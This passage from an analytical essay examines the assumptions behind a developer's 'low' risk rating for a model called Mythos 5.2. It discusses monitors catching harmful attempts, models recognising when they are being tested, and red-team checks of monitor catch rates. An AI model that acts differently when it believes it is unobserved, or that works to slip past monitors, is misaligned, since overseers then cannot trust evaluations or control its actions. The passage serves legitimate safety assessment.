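- Mythos 5.2 is similar enough to earlier Claude models for experience with them to carry over.
- The limits on covert capabilities that Anthropic measured in tests also apply in real use.
- Test awareness only partly undermines the alignment assessment.
- A model trying to cause serious harm would need several attempts, and monitors would catch at least one in time.
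- The eight ways of causing harm that Anthropic examined are a good guide to the ones it didn't think of.

Anthropic discusses most of these assumptions. It acknowledges, for example, that models may recognize tests more often than it believes and that their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as they grow. Its assessment therefore has much of the form of a certificate, with a claim, a setting and assumptions that others can dispute. But Liu requires the non-behavioral evidence in a certificate to be trusted, and much of the support for these assumptions comes from the same tests that may not be able to show enough. The evidence justifies some confidence in a rating of "low", but nobody can yet say how much of that confidence would remain if the sources shared a mistake.

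Some of the assumptions are easier to check than others. A red team can imitate a misbehaving model and count how many attempts the monitors catch. To check the assumption about test awareness, developers would have to compare the model's behavior in tests with its behavior when it is sure an opportunity to misbehave is real, but they can't safely give it the opportunities that matter most.
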